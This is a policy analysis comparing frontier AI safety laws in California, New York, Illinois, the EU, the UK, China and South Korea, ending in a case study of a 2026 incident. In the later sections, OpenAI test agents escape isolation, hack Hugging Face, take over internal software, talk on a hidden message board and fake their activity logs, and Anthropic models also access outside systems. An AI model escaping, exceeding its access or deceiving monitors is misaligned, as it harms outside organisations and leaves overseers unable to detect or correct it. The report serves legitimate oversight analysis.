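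Starting in 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying as a large developer, a company must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the lab may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The auditor then reports on whether the lab has substantially complied, describes any material deviations, and assesses the lab's internal controls in detail. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the lab must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and the copy it sends to the state is also redacted.

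Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work as intended. The company still decides what its processes are intended to do. An auditor can report that a lab didn't consult the biologists it had promised to consult, but has no deviation to report if the lab never promised to consult any, however unwise the omission. Likewise, an auditor could check whether a lab had held the emergency drills in its framework, but could not fault it under the statute for promising none.

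California has begun to regulate AI auditors. In September 2026, Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which set up a register of AI auditors and a voluntary state credential for organizations that verify AI systems. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, no developer needs an audit to do business in the state, though one of the laws lets an audit help reduce a company's liability for harm.

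### Models and developers that fall outside

The threshold of 10^26 operations measures the computation used to train a model, which is only a rough guide to what the model can do. Better training methods let a company reach the same ability with less computation. A company has no duties for a model just under the threshold, even if the model could help someone make a pathogen. New York's earlier version was narrower still, covering only models that also cost more than $100 million in computation, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The final act uses California's test.

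A lab can't avoid the threshold by splitting training into stages. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification by the developer. A model that takes 6 × 10^25 operations in its first phase and 5 × 10^25 in later ones is covered, because the total is 1.1 × 10^26.

Distillation, which trains a smaller model on a larger one's answers, is a bigger gap. Suppose the larger model was trained with 3 × 10^26 operations and the smaller one with 5 × 10^24. The smaller model used a twentieth of the threshold, but it may have gained much of the larger one's ability. None of the three statutes mentions distillation or adds the larger model's computation to the smaller one's total. A regulator might argue that the smaller model is a modification of the larger one, but that argument would be difficult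 to make if the smaller model began as a separate network and learned from the larger one only through its answers.

A lab that makes both models is still a frontier developer because of the larger one, but it probably needs no transparency report for the smaller one. A company that trains only the smaller model may have no duties.

Open weights raise a similar problem. A small firm might download a frontier model, remove its safeguards and release the result. California and New York define a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations to train a frontier model. The firm doesn't meet that definition, because another company did nearly all of the training.

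The revenue test leaves a different set of companies with light duties. A startup could raise $2 billion from investors, train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, and earn only $50 million a year. Investment isn't revenue, so the startup would be a frontier developer but not a large one. It would have to report critical safety incidents, avoid misleading the public about catastrophic risk, and publish a basic transparency report with details such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. It would not need a framework, a summary of its risk assessments, any filing on internal use or, in Illinois, an audit.

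Even the duties a startup does have are hard to enforce. The main penalty clause in each statute applies only to large developers, so a startup that concealed an incident would break the law without risking the civil penalty. The revenue test looks at the previous calendar year, so revenue growth counts only after a delay. A subsidiary of a rich company can't avoid the penalty by having little revenue of its own, because the statutes add the revenues of affiliated companies together.

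SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government and model outputs containing information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere, regardless of who builds the model. The law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a lab and a federal agency.

California's legislature stated in SB 53's opening findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risks in the future and may then require further legislation. The state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year and deliver its first recommendations by January 1, 2027. It must consider, among other things, whether outsiders could verify that a company is covered, which is difficult when only the company knows how much computation it used. The legislature would have to enact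 any changes the department recommends.

### The argument over disclosure first

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, is the fullest recent defense of this light approach. It starts from what it calls an "evidence dilemma". AI changes so fast that a government that acts early may lock in rules that don't work, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. The paper's solution is a disclosure law, which would let companies design their own precautions, since they have much of the technical expertise, and give governments evidence for later rules.

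The worry about acting too early is reasonable. If a legislature had required a particular safety test in 2024, labs might still be running it today, even though models have since become better at recognizing tests. Frameworks are easier to revise than statutes. If labs disclose different methods and then report what went wrong, lawmakers can also learn which methods are worth requiring. The approach has spread to New York and Illinois, which adopted similar laws within a year of SB 53.

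Ziosi and colleagues write that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter" of US policy, and that California needs to strengthen outside evaluation and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They also report that some risks that were hypothetical when the law passed are now documented, such as models finding unknown software flaws and getting into external databases. Waiting for evidence is therefore harder to justify than it was in 2025.

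Several of the contributors know the law well but also have a stake in it. The lead writer, Scott Singer, also worked on the 2025 state report behind SB 53. One member of the writing group has since joined Cal OES, which helps run the law, and another has joined Anthropic, which the law covers.

The main objection to SB 53 is that it relies much more on trust than on verification. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law "provides no systematic way to verify compliance". Enforcement would depend on press reports, tips from whistleblowers (whom the law protects from retaliation) and the attorney general's suspicions. The group also quoted Newsom's verdict that the bill "does a little, not enough". But Broadband Breakfast reported in February 2026 that Wiener thought SB 53 would make a good national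 standard, though he also expected audits to return under California's next governor.

The text of SB 53 largely supports the objection. It doesn't provide for audits, inspections or routine checks of whether a lab follows its framework. A lab must keep unredacted documents for five years, which would help an investigator who already suspected something, but the statute doesn't require anyone to review them. A lab could promise to rehearse a shutdown every month and then stop without saying so, and Cal OES might never find out.

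Newsom has since moved closer to the critics' position. After AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and attacked other companies' systems, he ordered state agencies to recommend changes by November 16, 2026, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The agencies' recommendations are to cover topics including independent verification of frameworks and the kill switch requirement he vetoed two years earlier.

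The evidence dilemma is a good reason for lawmakers not to prescribe safety measures before anyone knows which ones work, but a much weaker reason to leave a lab's promises unchecked. An auditor can tell whether a lab kept a promise without knowing whether the promise was wise. A shortage of qualified auditors would be a better argument for delay, and Ziosi and colleagues treat a strong system of outside verification as something that still has to be built. Illinois has given labs and auditors until 2028 to prepare.

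## What do the European Union, the United Kingdom, China and South Korea require?

The European Union goes further than any US state. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most capable models to test them, protect them from theft, reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce those duties with large fines and have a model taken off the market. The act is much less clear about models that a lab uses only internally. The United Kingdom relies mostly on voluntary cooperation, China mainly regulates services offered to the public, and South Korea has a safety statute with very small fines.

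### Which models the EU's heaviest duties cover

The act's heaviest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. Under Article 51, in the European Commission's consolidated text, a model is in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the act presumes once its training has used more than 10^25 operations.

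The EU's threshold is a tenth of the US states', so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations has systemic-risk duties in the EU but none under the three state laws. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. This power could close the gap that distillation opens in the US laws, if officials knew what a small distilled model could do.

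A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Labs usually know in advance how much computation a training run will use, so the Commission should often hear of a model before it is finished. Article 52 also lets a developer argue that its model is an exception, but the developer must prove it.

### What Articles 53 to 55 require

Article 53 requires developers of all general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of open-weight models are exempt from the first two duties unless the models pose systemic risk. Article 54 requires developers from outside the EU to appoint a representative there before they put a model on the market.

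For models with systemic risk, Article 55 adds four duties:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks from its development, release or use;
- track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay";
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

The second duty resembles a duty of care, though none of this amounts to licensing. Unlike a lab in California, a developer in the EU must mitigate systemic risks even if its own framework doesn't promise to.

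The duties have applied since August 2, 2025. Models already on the market by then have until August 2, 2027 to comply, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025). In July 2026 the EU amended the act and postponed its rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028. While the amendment was still being negotiated, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted that the delay did not directly affect the powers over general-purpose models.

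### The Code of Practice

Article 55 is short, and most of the practical detail comes from the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). The code sets out ten safety and security commitments for developers of systemic-risk models.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral were among the first to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. No major Chinese lab was on the initial list of signatories.

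Signing the code gives a company a recognized way to show that it complies with the act. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties, but must show the Commission that it meets them by "alternative adequate means". Adherence isn't conclusive proof of compliance, although the Commission must take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. A signatory can withdraw at any time, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on signing.

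Like the US laws, the code starts from a framework that the company writes. A signatory must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a planned training run will cross the threshold, and must finalize its framework within four weeks of that notice. Within five business days after that, it must give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, access to an unredacted copy. Before release, the company also sends the office a Model Report with its test results, its safeguards and a detailed justification for releasing the model.

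The code contains a stopping rule, which SB 53 lacks. A signatory may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they aren't, or soon won't be, it must act before proceeding, including by restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model if necessary. The company decides what "acceptable" means, but it must define measurable levels of risk for the main dangers, include at least one level that the model hasn't reached, leave a safety margin, and justify these choices to a regulator that can run its own tests on the model.

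Parts of the code come close to a contingency plan. The Model Report must describe the foreseeable conditions under which the company's justification would no longer hold, and those conditions could serve as triggers. The stopping rule lists possible actions, and the framework must allocate responsibility for managing risk. But the stopping rule sets no time limit for withdrawing a dangerous model, and the commitment on serious incidents doesn't require anyone to rehearse a response.

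#### Deadlines for reporting serious incidents

The act gives no number of days for reporting a serious incident involving a general-purpose model, but the code sets deadlines that depend on the type of harm.

| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | Initial report due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
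| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

Each period begins when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, and a reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report. The company then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The code allows for missed deadlines in "exceptional circumstances".

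The code requires a faster report for a power failure than for a death, possibly because disruption to infrastructure can spread while officials wait. California gives labs 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, which is much shorter than any deadline in the code. If a model copies its weights to an outside server without putting anyone in imminent danger, labs have five days to report it under the code, 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California.

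A company that hasn't signed can argue about what "undue delay" means. Signatories also have some room to argue, because the code distinguishes a serious incident from a "near miss", in which one could have happened but didn't. After a near miss, a company may have to reassess its framework and may have to include data on it in a later incident report, but the code sets no deadline for reporting the near miss itself.

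### What the AI Office can do, and what it has done

The Commission can demand documents and information from a developer. If the answers are insufficient, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model, appoint independent experts and request access, including to source code. Under Article 93, the Commission can then request safeguards, or ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer that doesn't comply with these requests.

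These powers are clearer than the export controls that the US government used against Anthropic, and they cover domestic customers as well as foreigners. They may also be slower to use, because the AI Office must consult a board of member states before an evaluation, and it can request safeguards under Article 93 only if that evaluation has raised a serious concern. A recall under the same article doesn't have that condition and need only be "necessary and appropriate", so the Commission could perhaps act quickly in an emergency, although it has no deadline to do so.

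For the first year, the AI Office held "technical compliance dialogues" with developers, which the European Commission's page on its enforcement powers describes as its first tool of choice. The office first used its formal powers on August 24, 2026, when it sent developers requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as August 29, but Borak (2026) reported the requests on August 26 in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

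More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. Some had to explain their copyright policies and missing summaries of training data. According to Nemko Digital, a certification company, developers of some of the most advanced models received safety questions about protection against theft by people or other AI systems, access for outside evaluators, and monitoring after release. Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Article 101 nevertheless allows fines for ignoring a request or answering it misleadingly.

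The requests followed several incidents in which models from leading labs had broken into other organizations' systems. On September 11 a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was high time for the companies to "get their house in order". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously raised a possible recall over specific incidents. The Commission is also building secure test environments to examine models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). So far it has reportedly asked questions and issued warnings, but has not used its power to order a recall.

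Staffing may limit what the office can do next. Agence Europe reported before enforcement began that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Lawfare cites a study by the think tank Pour Demain that found the planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's 2026 announcement of the start of enforcement, the office can draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a confidential channel for whistleblowers.

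### How large a fine could be

The maximum fine is 3% of a developer's worldwide revenue in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the calculation is:

0.03 × $20 billion = $600 million

California's maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, or 0.005% of the same company's revenue. New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for each repeat violation, so the company would have to commit about 200 of them in one state to owe $600 million.

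The EU also treats small companies differently from the US states. The fixed amount of €15 million applies to companies with revenue below €500 million, because 3% of their revenue would be less than that. A startup with revenue of €50 million could in theory owe €15 million, or 30% of its revenue, whereas the main penalties in the US state laws wouldn't apply to it.

These are upper limits. The Commission must find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, hear its side and keep the fine proportionate. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A first fine might be far below $600 million, but even a tenth of that would be 20 times New York's highest penalty for a single violation.

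### Does the act reach a model used only internally?

Most of the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models begin when a model is "placed on the market", which ordinarily means made available to customers in the EU. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before that point. On a simple reading, a lab could use a dangerous model internally for a year and have no obligations under the act until release.

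Recital 97 in the act's preamble, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in full, says the duties should not apply to a model used for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. But it then says that models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant obligations, before excluding models used only for research, development and prototyping before release. Recitals guide the interpretation of an EU law but can't create duties on their own, so a court would have to reconcile these sentences with the articles.

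Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) calls it an open question whether the act covers internal use, but argues that it covers most of it. Its main argument is that labs usually build a model into a system with tools and permissions before using it, and Recital 97 treats a model as placed on the market once its developer puts it into a system that is "put into service". On Apollo Research's narrow reading, the exemption for scientific research would not protect a model that helps to develop commercial products.

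The argument is stronger for some uses than for others. If a lab's unreleased model writes and maintains the software behind its public chatbot, the model is arguably essential to a service for customers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines supports applying the duties to such internal processes. If the same model only runs experiments on how to train its successor, the lab can say it is doing pre-release research. Apollo Research would answer that this research is meant to produce a product. A model still undergoing safety tests is the hardest to bring within the act, although it might also escape during testing.

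Apollo Research's readings of the act also depend on a connection with the EU, such as staff there who use the system or its output. An American lab that kept a model and all its output in California would have a strong argument that the act didn't apply.

The code partly fills the gap for companies that have signed it. Its stopping rule covers development and use as well as release, and risk assessment continues throughout a model's life. But the Model Report isn't due until just before release, so the AI Office might not get a full account of a model until staff had used it for months. SB 53 expressly covers internal use, though it is weaker in most other respects.

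### The United Kingdom

At the end of 2025 the United Kingdom had no law written for frontier models. The government had said in July 2024 that it would seek to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill. Lord Holmes, a Conservative member of the House of Lords, introduced his own bill in March 2025 to create an AI regulator, but bills from individual members rarely become law without the government's support.

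Britain relies mainly on the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, often before release. The tests give the government technical knowledge that a regulator would need. But the institute has no statutory powers, so labs can refuse or withdraw access, and it can't block a release even if the results are alarming.

In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments also persuaded 16 companies to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The companies promised to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. The second promise resembles the stopping rule in the EU's code, but no British regulator can enforce it.

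### China

China regulates AI mainly when it is offered to the public. Under its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities before offering a service that could influence public opinion or mobilize people. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, oversees the process. For a public chatbot, the process works much like a license, which makes it stricter than anything in the EU or the United States.

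The assessment mostly covers what a chatbot writes. Under a technical standard issued in 2024, companies are to test with a bank of at least 2,000 questions on 31 types of risk, including subversion, discrimination and breaches of privacy. A model capable of escaping from a developer's computers could still pass these tests. A company that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model and report to the authorities.

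The measures expressly exclude organizations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A Chinese lab can therefore train a model of any capability and use it internally without filing anything under the measures.

An amendment to China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 1, 2026, added AI to the law for the first time. The new article commits the government to supporting AI research and computing infrastructure, and to strengthening ethical rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision. It gives regulators a basis for later rules, but does not itself require labs to test frontier models or report incidents.

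China's guidance on the most severe AI risks is voluntary. The second version of its *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which official standards and cybersecurity bodies published in September 2025, discusses loss of control over AI and its misuse for weapons. Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a more detailed framework for frontier developers in July 2025. Neither document sets penalties for labs that ignore it.

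### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. Its safety duties apply only to AI systems trained with at least 10^26 operations. The government's enforcement decree sets this threshold, which roughly matches the US states' threshold. The decree also adds criteria, including how advanced the system is and how seriously it could affect people's lives, safety and rights, so a system can meet the threshold and still have no safety duties.

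The operator of a covered system must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. It must also set up a risk management system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The statute leaves the details to the ministry and does not itself specify who can shut a system down or how quickly.

The act can apply to conduct abroad that affects South Korea's market or users, and large foreign companies must appoint a local representative. It is aimed at businesses that provide AI or products that use it, so it probably doesn't cover a model that a lab uses only internally.

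The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. If a company breaches the safety duties, the ministry must first order it to correct the breach, and can fine it only if it disobeys. When the law took effect, the government promised not to impose any fines for at least a year. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $20,000 about every 30 seconds, so the order and the publicity around it would probably matter more than the fine.

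## Did the reporting laws cover the escape of OpenAI's test agents in July 2026?

California officials said their law did not cover the escape. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their isolated environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, which runs a widely used platform for sharing AI models and datasets. California's law, SB 53, was the only one of the three state laws then in force. Most of the incidents it makes reportable involve death, injury or enormous damage, and the break-in injured nobody. However, its clause on models that deceive their developer does not require injury and arguably did apply. The EU's code of practice fits the facts better, though it is unclear whether EU law applies to a model that its developer never released.

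### From the first signs to publication

The agents escaped during a test of their hacking skills, for which OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the accompanying technical report.

- Around May 26: an internal team saw an agent using the internet without permission and exchanging notes with other agents on an improvised message board.
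- June 27: a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test but advised that the test could continue.
- July 5: after another alert, staff found that agents had taken over a piece of shared internal software. They took it offline, and testing resumed two days later.
- July 9 to 13: agents carried out the attack, entering Hugging Face's production systems on July 11.
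- July 16: Hugging Face announced the break-in.
- July 19: OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own network.
- July 20: OpenAI linked this activity to the break-in and told Hugging Face.
- July 21: OpenAI published its first account.
- August 26: OpenAI published its full report.

Hugging Face had found and stopped the intrusion without OpenAI's help. Its July 16 notice, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), said that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and that the company had reported the matter to law enforcement. Hugging Face could tell that AI agents had carried out the attack, but not whose they were.

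OpenAI told Hugging Face within a day of its alarm going off on July 19, and told the public within two. But by July 19, eight days had passed since the agents entered Hugging Face's systems, and about 54 since the internal team saw the first signs. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or grasp its significance, although responders had identified it on June 27. The company concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

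### Four kinds of critical safety incident

SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA, lists four kinds of critical safety incident that a developer must report to Cal OES, California's emergency services office.

| What SB 53 makes reportable | The facts of July 2026 | Reportable? |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or changing or copying them out, that results in death or bodily injury | No known injury | No |
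| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized | Real harm, but far below the scale of a catastrophe | Almost certainly not |
| Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury | Agents acted outside OpenAI's direction, with no known injury | No |
| A frontier model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Some agents hid what they were doing | Arguable |

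SB 53's clause on catastrophic risk partly fits the escape. The law's definition of such a risk includes a model evading its developer's control or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and the agents did both. But the risk must also be one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The clause refers only to "harm", so a lawyer could argue that a smaller loss might count if it came from a risk that could have been catastrophic. That reading is strained, because a risk of 50 deaths has hardly "materialized" when nobody has died.

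The statute doesn't define "loss of control". At a state legislative hearing on August 10, John Lindsay of OpenAI said the phrase has both technical and legal meanings. Lindsay said the relevant factors include whether a model is pursuing the objective it was given and whether humans could contain it. Lindsay declined to classify the incident until OpenAI had finished investigating, according to CalMatters' transcript of the hearing, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). Even if the incident counts as a loss of control, SB 53's loss-of-control clause covers it only if it caused an injury.

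At the same hearing, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. A spokesperson for the office told the news site that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Neither explanation goes through the four kinds of incident one by one.

This may not have settled the matter, for two reasons. *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), the legislators' briefing paper from the Assembly Select Committee on Cybersecurity and Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, described reportable incidents as those resulting in death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. It left out deception, so anyone who relied on the paper's summary would have had no reason to consider deception. Snow also testified 16 days before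 OpenAI and outside investigators published their reports on how the agents had behaved.

### Did the agents deceive OpenAI?

OpenAI reported in August that some agents had tried to conceal their behavior, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated with another research group, Redwood Research. METR found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, Mission Local reports. Faking a log misleads anyone who uses it to monitor the agent, so it looks like the kind of deception SB 53 describes.

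Most of the attack is irrelevant to this clause, because an agent that exploits a software flaw has not necessarily deceived its developer. The case for a report therefore depends on the concealment. It also requires the main model involved to have been a frontier model, which is likely but unconfirmed. OpenAI describes it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its leading models, but does not give the computation used to train it. The model was for internal use only, but SB 53 covers such models too.

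#### The exception for evaluations

Labs sometimes test whether a model will deceive them. Without an exception, they might have to report to the state each time a model lied in such a test. SB 53 therefore excludes deception in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".

OpenAI designed its July test to elicit hacking, not deception. In its first public account, OpenAI (2026) said that the test prompted models to "pursue advanced exploitation using complex attack paths" to measure their cyber capabilities. If "this behavior" means deceiving the developer, which is how the sentence reads, a hacking test doesn't qualify for the exception. OpenAI could answer that testing whether a model can get around defenses, with safeguards off, naturally encourages it to hide what it did. But that would stretch the exception well beyond its purpose. A lab can prepare for deception it plans to elicit,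 but if it discovers deception while testing something else, it has learned that its monitoring may be unreliable.

The activity in May doesn't raise this difficulty, because it arose in training runs, some of them on ordinary tasks such as completing a spreadsheet. But leaving notes for other agents isn't obviously deceptive, even when the developer hasn't allowed it. The terms METR and Redwood Research agreed with OpenAI let them examine only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, so their work can't show whether agents were also faking records in May.

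#### What counts as a materially increased risk

The deception must also occur "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", and the statute includes no method for measuring the increase. OpenAI's own description of the incident supports reporting it. The company called it a "warning shot" and evidence that, without proper safeguards, capable agents can work around technical controls and take dangerous actions that no human directed. An agent that can hide an attack on a technology company might also be able to hide one on a hospital or a power grid.

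On the other hand, these agents were trying to get the answers to a test. They took limited data, and OpenAI found no effect on its own customers. A lab could also argue that the deception itself must demonstrate the increased risk, and that a few faked log entries are weak evidence about the chance of 50 deaths.

The text can be read either way, though the facts published in August make the case for a report stronger than it looked when Snow testified. In practice, the lab is the first to decide whether an incident is reportable. If its lawyers conclude that it isn't, Cal OES may have nothing to review unless a member of the public reports the incident or the lab announces it.

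### How the definition narrowed in 2025

An earlier draft of SB 53 would probably have covered the break-in. Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) sets out the bill as it stood on July 8, 2025, when three of the four definitions were broader:

- Unauthorized access to a model's weights was reportable whether or not anyone was injured.
- Loss of control was reportable if it caused "damage to rights in money or property", as well as death or injury.
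- Deceiving the developer to subvert its controls was reportable without any proof of increased catastrophic risk. The exception for evaluations was already there.

Hugging Face had to rebuild compromised machines, replace credentials and hire forensic specialists. Those costs would arguably have counted as damage to its money or property, which would have made the incident a reportable loss of control. The concealment would have been a second ground for reporting, and OpenAI could not have avoided it by disputing the level of risk.

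The narrower wording was in place by September 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed it among changes made "to address opposition concerns" and said it reduced certain categories to incidents "that actually result in harm". That description fits the new limits on theft of weights and loss of control. The deception clause still doesn't require harm, but it now includes a test of increased risk.

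One change strengthened the bill by lowering the threshold for a catastrophic risk from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries in the July draft to more than 50 in the final law. But the final law also dropped a requirement that would have brought SB 53 closer to a contingency plan. The July draft would have required developers to describe the steps they would take after a critical safety incident, including whom they would notify and when. The final law requires them to describe only how they approach "identifying and responding to" such an incident.

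Business groups wanted the reporting rule to be even looser. California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis prepared for the Assembly's vote, quotes a joint letter from the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations. The groups argued that a company may not know all the facts within 15 days of discovering an incident, and that a $1 million fine was excessive for what might be a paperwork error. The first point is true of OpenAI, which published its full report 38 days after the July 19 alert. But SB 53 initially requires only a short, plain statement, which the developer can amend later, and OpenAI published much more than that within two days.

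State Senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047, the vetoed predecessor of SB 53, would have covered the incident. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047, has since called for SB 53 to be strengthened.

### The same facts under the other laws

The result would have been much the same if New York's and Illinois's laws had been in force, since their definitions nearly match California's. OpenAI would have had to report the escape only if the deception clause applied, but it would have had to do so sooner than under California's law.

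The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, requires a company to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model even if nobody is injured. The agents gained administrator-level access at Hugging Face and later took control of a research cluster at OpenAI, so both companies suffered breaches that would be hard to call minor.

Whether EU law applied to the models is a harder question. An unreleased research model did most of the damage, and it is unsettled how far the AI Act applies to internal use. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released, also took part in the intrusion. If that model was on the EU market, OpenAI would have struggled to argue that its reporting duty didn't apply. Even so, the Commission could not yet impose fines in July.

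#### When a report would have been due

For OpenAI, the reporting period could have begun around May 26 with the internal team's observations, on July 5 when staff found that agents had taken over internal software, or on July 19 with the alert. The table shows when a report would have been due if the company had owed one.

| Starting date | New York and Illinois (72 hours) | EU code (5 days) | California (15 days) |
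|---|---|---|---|
| May 26 | May 29 | May 31 | June 10 |
| July 5 | July 8 | July 10 | July 20 |
| July 19 | July 22 | July 24 | August 3 |

If the deadlines are counted from July 19, OpenAI published its blog post before any of them passed. A blog post isn't a formal report, but a formal report would have added little to what the authorities could already read in the post.

The May events probably weren't reportable. Under the state laws, only the deception clause could have applied, and the evidence of deception in May is thin. Under the EU code, unauthorized internet access that had not yet led to a serious breach might have been a "near miss", for which the code sets no reporting deadline. If the events had been reportable, even California's slow deadline, counted from May 26, would have fallen a month before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. A warning then might have led someone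 to ask why the tests were continuing.

By July 5, agents had taken over part of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which may already have been a serious cybersecurity breach under the EU code. If so, the code required a report by July 10, the day before the intrusion into Hugging Face began. That argument is weaker if only the unreleased model was involved at that stage, because the reporting duty may not cover internal use.

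None of the starting dates is certain, because each depends on whose knowledge counts. An engineer may see something odd weeks before an executive understands it. If the deadline runs only from when the executive understands the problem, a lab with poor internal communication gets more time to report. If it runs from when the engineer first notices something, a lab could miss the deadline before anyone with authority has heard of the problem.

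### Similar incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta

Press reports link OpenAI to two other incidents besides the Hugging Face attack. The day before OpenAI took responsibility for that attack, the company said it had paused a pre-release model that escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a code-sharing site, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Mission Local cites a Reuters report tying OpenAI to agents that hijacked a German website in May.

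After reading about the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 of its own test logs. On July 30 it disclosed three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' systems. Kyla Guru of Anthropic told the hearing recorded by CalMatters that Claude had not broken out of anything. An outside company running the tests had left the internet connected by mistake, while Anthropic had told Claude in its instructions that it had no internet access. The three organizations had names very similar to those of the test's example targets.

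These cases are easier to classify than OpenAI's. SB 53 would not have required a report. Nobody was reported injured, and according to Anthropic, the models were attacking what they took to be test targets and did not try to deceive their developer. One of the models wasn't a frontier model, and for such models the law only encourages reporting. Guru told legislators that the state should consider whether the law's computing threshold was still right, now that less capable models were also doing dangerous things.

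Anthropic's review also shows the value of making incidents public. Reports to Cal OES are confidential, and SB 53 has no provision for warning other labs or possible victims. If OpenAI had filed only a confidential report, Anthropic might not have known to check its logs.

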